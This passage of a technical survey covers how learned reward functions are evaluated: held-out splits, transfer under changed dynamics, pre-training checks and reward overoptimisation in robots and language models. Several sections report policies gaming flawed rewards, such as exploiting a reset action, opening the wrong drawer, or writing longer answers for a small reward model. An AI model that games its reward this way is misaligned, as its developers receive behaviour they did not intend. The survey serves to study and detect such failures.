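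| Signal added to the success reward | Average success over the course of training | Success at the last evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Robometer, as released | 20.8% | 49.6% |
| Progress labels | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Progress labels and preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Event relations only | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Progress labels and event relations | 36.7% | 74.7% |

The 95.0% accuracy on held-out pairs is for the version with preferences, not the full Event2Reward model. On the four tasks in the table, that version reached 98.3%, but policies trained on its reward did no better than those trained with progress labels alone. The model has one output that compares two whole videos and another that estimates progress at each moment. The accuracy test used the comparison output, but the policies were trained on the progress output. Anyone who reports a static test next to a training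 result should check that both used the same function.

The version trained only on event relations failed for another reason. It got the direction of lost progress right in 59% of comparisons, more often than any other version. But its scores varied by only 0.002 on average within a recording, compared with 0.51 for the version with both kinds of label, so the shaping term was almost zero. A rank correlation would not have revealed this problem because it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

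The averages also don't show how much results differed between seeds. On one of the four tasks, the best version succeeded 53% of the time at the last evaluation, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. With five seeds, a spread this large is possible only if some policies had almost mastered the task and others had learned almost nothing.

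## Testing on new tasks and changed environments

Training a policy in the environment where the reward was learned can't reveal reward errors that matter only in other environments. For example, the reward that swapped B and C produced a perfect policy as long as A was reachable. To find such errors in advance, evaluators leave something out of the reward's training data, such as a person, a wall position or a whole task, and test the reward on it.

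### What to hold out

A good result supports a claim only about the kind of thing that was new in the test.

| Held out | Example | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | The same task, with new random seeds for the policy | The reward works reliably with this algorithm on this task |
| Trajectories | New attempts by the same people at the same tasks | The reward fits behaviour like its training data |
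| Goal positions | A hole in a new place | The reward responds to where the goal is |
| People | All data from some participants | The reward works for new people in the same setup |
| Dynamics or layout | A moved wall or a stronger motor | The reward doesn't depend on how the old environment worked |
| Robot bodies | A robot with a different arm | The reward doesn't depend on one robot's appearance or movements |
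| Whole tasks | Closing a window, after training on opening one | The reward can score tasks it never trained on |

None of these claims implies the others. For instance, Wang and Fitzgerald tested their functions on new people but kept the holes in the same places.

Test data chosen at random are often more similar to the training data than they seem. Suppose 20 people each record five attempts at each of ten tasks, and a program puts a random fifth of the 1,000 recordings in the test set. For 99.8% of the test recordings, the training set will contain another attempt by the same person at the same task. The reward function could then score well by recognising each person's habits.

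To test a learned reward function on new people doing new tasks, the evaluator could reserve four people and two tasks, then train the reward function on the 640 recordings of the other people doing the other tasks. Only 40 recordings show the reserved people doing the reserved tasks. The remaining 320 could be used for two more tests, with 160 recordings of familiar people doing new tasks and 160 of new people doing familiar tasks. Comparing the results of these two tests would show whether new people or new tasks cause more errors.

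Splitting preference pairs at random can also leak training data into the test set. Each of Tien and colleagues' training trajectories appeared in 323 pairs, so a random split of the pairs would have put practically every trajectory in both the training and test sets. They avoided this by using separate trajectories for testing.

How to split data into training and test sets depends on the claim being tested. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people's choices in a pedestrian task and a highway-driving task. Its test sets contain 8 of 40 maps and 4 of 22 traffic scenarios, which the researchers chose before any evaluation to represent the full range of difficulty. All participants in a task used the same maps or scenarios, so the same people appear in both the training and test sets. This is a sensible way to test predictions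 of how these participants act in new situations, but it provides little evidence about how well the model predicts new participants' choices.

### When only the random seed is new

The smallest change is a new random seed for policy training. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tested its effect in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. In their system, LEARN-Opt, language models write reward functions as code, invent measures for judging the resulting policies, and revise the best candidate. The researchers ran the system ten times per task, always with the same seed for policy training.

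They then trained five policies on each final reward, one with the original seed and four with new ones. They call the score with the original seed *peak performance* and the average over the other four *generalisation performance*. The task and the robot stay the same, so this tests a much narrower kind of generalisation than a new task would. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

| Task and measure | Peak | Generalisation | Simulator's default reward, new seeds |
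|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 6.27 | 5.30 | 7.04 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 4.93 | 4.46 | 5.79 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Robot arm, share of steps with the cabinet open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The two scores differ most on the cabinet task. LEARN-Opt's best peak result there was 0.82, more than twice the default reward's score, but its best generalisation result was 0.52. With a standard deviation of 0.35 over four seeds, 0.52 isn't clearly better than the default reward's 0.36.

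Cardenoso and Caarls suspect that LEARN-Opt overfits its rewards to the original seed. Choosing the best of many candidates on one seed favours those that happen to do well on it, which would produce such a gap. But EUREKA, an earlier system that also selected its rewards on this seed, often did better on the new seeds, so selection may not be the whole explanation. The gap doesn't matter to someone who needs only one good policy, because they can keep the policy from the seed that worked well. The generalisation score is the relevant one for anyone who wants to reuse the reward.

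### Changing the maze or the robot's body

The usual test with changed dynamics comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). They learned a reward from demonstrations in one environment, froze it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch in a changed environment. They then scored the policy with the true reward.

In one task, a point mass had to go left around a wall while the reward was being learned, and right around it in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They averaged each result over five runs. In the last two columns, 0% is the return from reusing a policy that imitated the expert in the old environment, and 100% is the return from training on the true reward in the new one.

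| What the agent used in the new environment | Return, maze | Return, ant | Gap closed, maze | Gap closed, ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy from the old environment | −29.9 | −58.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Learned reward that depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 | −6% | 5% |
| Learned reward that depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 | 98% | 51% |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 | 100% | 100% |

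The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward in the maze. On the ant, it closed only half of the gap to the true reward's performance, although the robot learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs.

The old policy is an important control, because if it still does well in the changed environment, the change is too small to test the reward. A method's failure in a new environment is also weak evidence of poor transfer unless the method worked in the original one. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method, failed both transfer tests, but it had also done poorly on the original tasks.

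### Why a reward can depend on the old environment

The state-and-action reward failed because adversarial training without further restrictions tends to recover the optimal advantage, which depends on where each action leads. When the mass is at 1 m on the line, the optimal advantage is 0 for the command "move 0.4 m left" and −1.39 for "move 0.4 m right". If the motor is then wired backwards, each command moves the mass the other way. A frozen reward that depends only on position and command still gives 0 for "left", which now takes the mass away from the goal. An agent trained on this reward would repeat that command forever and collect the highest possible return.

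In general, a shaped reward of this kind has the form

$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state to which action $a$ led in the old environment. If the same action now leads somewhere else, the shaping terms no longer cancel along a trajectory. Fu and colleagues therefore train the sum of a reward $g$ and a separate shaping term $h$:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

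"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" trains a reward term $g$ together with a shaping term $h$, then keeps only $g$. The paper proves that $g$ can recover the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. In tests on small random environments with 16 states, a learned reward that depended only on the state matched the true reward and trained an optimal policy after the dynamics changed. Policies trained on a learned reward that also depended on the action did little better than random after the change.

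The proof also requires all states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. A checkerboard on which every move changes the colour of the agent's square fails this condition, because no link connects a black square to a white one. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward on black squares and −1 on white ones doesn't change the best behaviour on this board, since every path alternates between the colours. But if a new environment let the agent stand still, it could stay on a black square and collect the extra 0.9 at every step.

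Potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics when the reward takes the actual next state as an input, so Fu and colleagues go too far in stating that only a state-only reward keeps the right policy under every possible change. With the reversed motor, a reward that uses the actual next state would correctly give −1.39 for the command "left", since the mass ends up at 1.4 m. A disadvantage of state-only rewards is that they can't penalise effort. When Fu and colleagues imitated an expert on HalfCheetah without changing anything, the state-only version earned a return of 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

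Another remedy is to collect demonstrations in several environments, so that fewer reward functions fit all the demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the dynamics for each new demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the expert's reward. They prove a bound on how many demonstrations this takes, and in their experiments the method needed significantly fewer.

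Later researchers had mixed results with the original test. *f-IRL* (2020) couldn't match the published result on the disabled ant, and in *OPIRL* (2021) the older methods didn't produce near-optimal policies in the changed maze. A state-only adversarial reward also did badly when Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in PointMaze, but it had failed in the original maze too. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Transfer depended on the policy-training algorithm used to learn the reward. Rewards learned with PPO transferred well, while those learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

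### A searched reward on one new task

A new task is a harder test than a new wall, because the goal changes too. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested rewards that came from a search instead of human data. The search tried many candidates and favoured those with which agents learned two grid-world tasks best. Each candidate added a bonus to the task's own reward for four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each event has a "need" $h_k$ that starts at 0.5, falls when the event happens, and may slowly refill. The bonus is the drop in a weighted sum of squared needs:

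$$r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}), \qquad V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

The held-out task was KeyCorridorS3R2, in which an agent must find a key in a side room and then open a locked door. Metoyer published the planned comparisons before running the search. A seed counts as solved if the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time at the end of training.

| Bonus added to the task reward | Average success during training | Seeds solved |
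|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| For new views only | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from CMA-ES, an adaptive search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed, with task-specific events | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES reward beat all three registered comparators (the first three rows). The hand-designed reward did much better than the CMA-ES reward, but it had an advantage on this task because it counted only picking up the key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, one of the two training tasks, the hand-designed reward used general events like the other rewards and scored 0.073, compared with 0.349 for the CMA-ES reward.

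Metoyer suggests that the CMA-ES reward fell short because the agent was rewarded only for the first door. The weight is 0.406, so the agent receives 0.406 × 0.5² = 0.10 for the first door or box and nothing for later ones, because that need never refills. The agent may collect this bonus at an ordinary door before it reaches the locked one. But the hand-designed reward has both task-specific events and a need for doors that refills, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

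One held-out task can show that transfer is possible, but not how common it is. The 20 seeds measure how much training varies on this task, so adding more would provide no information about other tasks. Even if the task had been chosen at random, one success would rule out only the possibility that the reward helps on fewer than 5% of tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates below 80% would take 14 successes on 14 randomly chosen tasks. But this task wasn't chosen at random, since Metoyer had rejected three other candidates that were too easy or too hard for agents with simpler rewards.

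A changed environment can also give the agent a new way to exploit a reward. Metoyer retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward on DoorKey, the other training task, after adding a free action that set every need to zero. Using this action at the start of an episode gives the agent a bonus of 0.64, the maximum for a whole episode. The average bonus per episode rose from 0.592 to 0.637, but average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents reached with the task reward alone.

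After a reset, the agent still received a reward for solving the task, but it lost the bonuses that guided it, because the needs for picking up, dropping and opening don't refill. The search could not have selected against this weakness because its environments had no reset action. Metoyer recommends that the environments used for selection include exploits that people can foresee.

### New tasks described in words

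Language-conditioned rewards can be tested on many new tasks because each task needs only a new instruction. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained such a reward on videos and instructions, including five demonstrations for each of 20 simulated manipulation tasks, and pre-trained a policy on the same tasks. It then continued training the policy on eight unseen tasks, such as closing a window when the demonstrations had shown only how to open one.

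After 100,000 steps, the success rate, averaged over the middle half of the results, was 79% with ReWiND's reward and about 40% with the best competing learned reward. It was near zero with a success bonus alone, so the learned reward helped the policy find solutions. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%, though two of the five resembled the training tasks.

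These results don't show that the learned reward could define a new task by itself, because the simulated agents also received a bonus of 200 for true success, and a person supplied the success signal in the real experiments. Progress scores are at most 1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps, so a robot that stayed at 90% progress throughout would collect about 115. Finishing would still give more reward, even with serious errors in the progress score. Zhang and colleagues also chose the eight tasks because the pre-trained policy already behaved reasonably on them, so the result may not hold for tasks where that policy starts badly.

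Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, compared it with RoboReward on a real robot, using each reward model to decide when the task was complete as well. The initial policy succeeded 20% of the time. Training with Robometer raised success to 85%, and training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

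### Finding the cause of a failure

A policy can fail on a new task because the reward is wrong there, because training does not produce the behaviour that earns high reward, or because nobody specified the goal. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to check for each one separately.

An evaluator can check whether the reward is wrong before training anything by using it to score known successes and failures from the new task. Zhang and colleagues also scored every video under every instruction, since a reward that uses the instruction should give its highest scores to the matching pairs. This check would catch a model that gives the maximum score for moving any object. It might miss wrongly high rewards for behaviour that appears in no recording, so the failed policy's behaviour is worth scoring too.

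The true-reward control shows whether exploration is the problem. Agents never solved KeyCorridorS3R2 with the task reward alone but always did with the hand-designed bonus, so the task was learnable with better guidance. In a simulated experiment, Liang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing two unfamiliar tasks that agents eventually solve with only a success signal. They could then compare learning speed, and their reward made learning two to four times as efficient. This choice excludes tasks that agents would never solve without guidance.

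A poor starting policy can also prevent exploration. On the real robot, ReWiND didn't help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task. Zhang and colleagues had penalised departures from the pre-trained policy to keep the robot safe, which also made the policy's mistakes harder to correct. Training on the same reward from a different starting policy would help show whether the reward caused the failure.

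A test is flawed if it leaves the goal unspecified. A reward learned for a goal at 0 can't reflect a move to 0.5 m, so its failure there doesn't measure how well it learned the original goal. Instructions can also be incomplete, as "put the cup in the box" is when there are two boxes. An evaluator can check for this by showing several people the instruction and some possible outcomes, then asking which outcomes count as success. If they disagree, no reward can match all of their judgements.

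*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the agent one demonstration of an unseen task to show it the goal, then changes the dynamics but keeps the goal the same. One demonstration can be ambiguous, however. If a mass moves from 1 m to 0.5 m and stops, the goal might be to reach 0.5 m or to cover half the distance to 0. A second demonstration starting at 0.8 m would distinguish these goals, because the mass would stop at 0.5 m under the first and 0.4 m under the second.

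## Whether tests before training predict what training produces

Training a policy takes a lot of time and compute, so developers want a quick test that predicts which rewards are worth training on. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour and found three ways of validating them: agreement with human labels, the performance of the policy that a method trains, and how reliable the method remains when a policy exploits its mistakes. Only the first needs no optimisation, so its value as an early test depends on how well it predicts the other two.

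### Success and failure rising together

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case where a policy learned the wrong behavior even though the usual tests before and during training both looked good. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The researchers read these outcomes from the simulator, so a reward model's mistakes couldn't affect how attempts were classified.

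The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers trained it further on Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of each attempt. As a control, they instead trained it on how far the middle drawer had actually opened. Each run used 5,040 attempts. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs each for Robometer and the control and three for each of the others.

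| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Luo and colleagues later added three more runs each for Robometer and the control. Wrong-drawer failures rose more in all eight Robometer runs than in any of the eight control runs (p = 0.0002). About half of the successes that Robometer training added were also flawed, because the robot opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one.

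Robometer's published recipe ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment on the same task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on a physical arm with a cabinet of the same dimensions, for 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer-trained policies in 24.2%, and the control policies in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures has a wide 95% interval, from 4.2 to 25.0, but each of the three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer more often (9, 11 and 9 times in 40 trials) than any of the three controls (3, 5 and 4 times).

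A second experiment, with a different starting policy and cabinet layout, shows where the new failures came from. It compared the same 512 scenarios before and after each of five Robometer runs. Of the attempts that had opened neither drawer far enough to count, training turned 302 into successes and 189 into wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. So training replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened one of the drawers, rather than trading successes for wrong-drawer failures.

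### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

A common accuracy measure for success detectors is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the first starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks respectable. But this number is an average over two kinds of failure:

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda)A_N$$

$A_W$ is the AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures, $A_N$ is the AUROC for successes against all other failures, and $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. The 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures, so $\lambda$ is 72/424, or 0.17. Robometer scored 0.539 on the wrong-drawer failures, barely better than guessing, and 0.914 on the rest:

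$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. With the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures usually did score higher than successes. Over all the attempts collected before and during training, the AUROC against these failures was 0.372, but the overall AUROC was still 0.813.

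Luo and colleagues also rescored recorded attempts under different instructions. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, Robometer gave an average of 0.75 to attempts that had opened the middle drawer and 0.60 to attempts that had opened the top one. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero. Robometer's scores therefore depended on whether the instruction was to open a drawer, but they did not favor attempts that opened the correct one.

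Splitting the AUROC by type of failure exposes this weakness, but it doesn't show whether training will make the failure more common, because that depends on what training does with the scores.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

Fine-tuning usually keeps a policy from moving too far from where it started. In its standard form, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

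where $r$ is the learned reward for a whole attempt, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets how much distance from $\pi_0$ costs. To solve this, define a new distribution over attempts,

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

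The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, so the optimal policy is $\pi_\beta$. Ideal training therefore takes the attempts the starting policy already makes and reweights them by $e^{r/\beta}$.

When $\beta$ is large, training changes the policy only a little, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The share of attempts that end in outcome $c$ then becomes

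$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the mean reward of attempts with that outcome, and $\bar r$ is the mean over all attempts. Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean.

On the first drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes score far above the overall mean, so both should become more common. Under the simplifying assumptions that every attempt scores the mean for its outcome and that $\beta$ is 1, successes rise from 17.2% to 23.1% of attempts, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14.1% to 18.4%, and other failures fall from 68.8% to 58.5%. A reward can correctly rank successes above wrong-drawer failures and still make both more common, as long as most attempts score lower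 than either.

Under strong optimisation, by contrast, only the very highest scores matter as $\beta$ approaches zero. Among all the attempts collected with the second starting policy, 13 of Robometer's 16 highest scores went to wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues saw the effect of this in a restricted version of the task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of noise that steered the robot. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Someone tracking the success rate would notice this fall, but would miss the earlier stage when wrong-drawer failures and successes were both rising.

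The training algorithm doesn't solve the formula exactly, and it can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. To see how much this matters, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's attempts until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, and the eight Robometer runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2. For the second starting policy, the predicted increases were 4.1 and 3.9, and the actual increases were 8.4 and 3.8. The predicted directions were correct, but the size of a change could be off by a factor of two.

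### A check with nine correct predictions

Luo and colleagues turned the formula into a check that needs no training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenarios.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean reward than the attempts they compete with.

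On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure is compared with the mean of all attempts, because it can replace any other kind of attempt. The other task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a second cube, the decoy, nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the right cube, and it is therefore compared with successful stacks.

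The table shows all nine studies. Asterisks mark the two predictions that the researchers made after training, and the "restored" reward is a repair described below.

| Task | Reward | Mean reward, wrong object | Mean reward, competing attempts | Wrong-object rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy* | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
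| Drawer, first policy | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second policy* | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, first policy | Restored Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in second position | Robometer | about 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |
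| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | Restored Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

The check predicted the outcome correctly every time. (The small rise from 14% to 16% also occurred with the true reward.) The stacking results are the most convincing, because swapping the two cubes reversed both the prediction and the outcome. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. When the decoy was in that position, training on Robometer raised wrong stacks to 69%, while training on the true reward eliminated them. When the target was in that position, training on Robometer also eliminated them.

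The nine studies aren't independent, since they cover only two tasks and three starting policies. The check's result also depends heavily on which competing attempts are chosen. If Luo and colleagues had compared wrong stacks with all attempts, as on the drawer task, the check would have flagged both Robometer placements in which wrong stacks disappeared. An evaluator therefore has to understand how the starting policy chooses between outcomes before applying the check.

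In the restricted drawer task, the gap between the mean reward of wrong-drawer failures and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the increase in those failures, while the AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures correlated at only 0.10. These figures come from just five training runs, and a random ordering of five runs would reach a rank correlation of 0.80 about once in fifteen tries. Across 26 restricted settings on both tasks, the full reweighting formula gave rank correlations of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. This is much stronger evidence for the theory, but it isn't a pure forecast, because the researchers chose $\beta$ to match the reward gain each run achieved.

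The check needed between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run used 5,040. On a physical robot, a person can label the attempts from video. The check would have worked there too, because on the starting policy's 120 real trials, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 overall.

### Repairing a flagged reward

If the check flags a reward, the reward itself has to change. Wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler training, such as a shorter run, reduces these failures without eliminating them.

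To compute the restored reward in the table, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position after each simulated attempt. They then rendered the video again and had Robometer score the new version, in which a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have achieved nothing. In the stacking placement where Robometer had caused the most harm, training on the restored reward raised success from 19% to 82% with no wrong stacks. On the drawer task, the restored reward did about as well as the true reward, and policies trained on it opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the physical robot. Rendering the video again without moving any objects didn't help, so the rendering itself didn't cause the improvement.

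Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm. The restored reward avoids this problem, but it requires a simulator that can put objects back.

### Failures that nobody has named

The check can only find a failure that someone has thought to label. If Luo and colleagues had counted only successes and failures, the average would have hidden the wrong-drawer failures, as the AUROC did. The starting policy must also already produce the failure, since reweighting can't increase something that never happens. The reward function that led Tien and colleagues' Reacher arm to fold up and spin might have passed this kind of check if no attempt before training had looked like that.

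Training a model to detect where a reward goes wrong reduces the need to list failures. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to score predicted videos of what a robot would do. They trained a second model, an auditor, to recognise when the reward model was likely to overrate an attempt, using cases where the simulator had carried out the same actions. Robot policies then learned by imitating the selected attempts, and adding the auditor to the selection raised average success by 1.47 percentage points. The gain was modest, and the auditor needs a trusted score for each attempt it learns from. In this study, that score combined progress, correctness of the goal and other qualities the researchers had specified, so they had to define good execution instead of listing failures.

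### Overoptimisation in language models

Comparing many rewards is easier with language models, because the policy produces text and training needs no robot or physics simulator. The classic measurements of overoptimisation also used language models.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained proxy models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised policies against the proxies. As Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the gold model was generally much larger than the proxies to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose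 and then fell, although larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the proxy and its data. The gain is largest when $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and back to zero when $\ln d = a/b$. The second distance is always $e$ times the first, about 2.7, so all the improvement has gone once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A penalty on the divergence didn't measurably improve the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance. This resembles the drawer task, where gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

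Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same curve describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality, they found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

The curve is better at describing overoptimisation than at predicting it. Gao and colleagues found that its constants change smoothly with the proxy's size, which allows some extrapolation within a family of models, but nobody can determine them for an unfamiliar reward model before training on it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that the original study varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

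### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Most developers rely on benchmark accuracy to evaluate a reward model before training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues found only a weak positive relation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The strength of the relation also depended on how they measured accuracy. In 2025, Kim, Kang and colleagues studied evaluation through overoptimisation and also found that ranking accuracy was an imperfect predictor.

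*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that higher scores on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, didn't necessarily lead to better results on a test of open-ended answers. The reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

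*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more specialised benchmark better predicts the results of training. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two good answers to a user's question, only one of which meets that user's personal requirements. The researchers trained a small language model against each of six reward models, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A larger model then scored the trained models' answers against the users' requirements. The figures below are averages over three subject areas.

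| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.333 |
| Skywork, 8B | 68.5% | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1B | 66.9% | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3B | 66.8% | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 |

The policy scored 0.136 before training, so training with two of the reward models made it clearly worse. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy, which scored almost as high as the best.

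Spearman's correlation between accuracy and policy score was 0.37, and 0.26 when the reward models only picked the best of 16 answers, without any training. Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor because two older personalised benchmarks had correlations of at most 0.14. However, a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. They reply that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand comparisons per subject area. This makes the individual accuracies reliable, but the correlation is still based on only six reward models. Leaving out the smallest InternLM2 model would raise it from 0.37 to 0.90, which doesn't justify excluding that model but does show that a correlation across six models is weak evidence.

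The same problem affects other benchmarks. On *PRMB* (2026), which covers long counselling conversations, accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the answers that reward models selected, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that the comparison used only nine reward models, too few to show that the two correlations differ. It also tested only selection, so it can't show what happens once a policy starts adapting to the reward.

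### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing the better answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They trained the same policy with each model. The learned reward rose steadily both times, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated with RRM-32B.

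The researchers traced the difference to correct choices made for bad reasons. In their example, a user upset about a presentation that went terribly gets one sympathetic reply and one clinical one. A reward model can correctly prefer the sympathetic reply but give that reply's bulleted list as the reason, and a policy trained on that judgement may learn to write lists. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

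Lai and colleagues counted a judgement as correct only if both the choice and the reason were right. This stricter score correlated with the average performance of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

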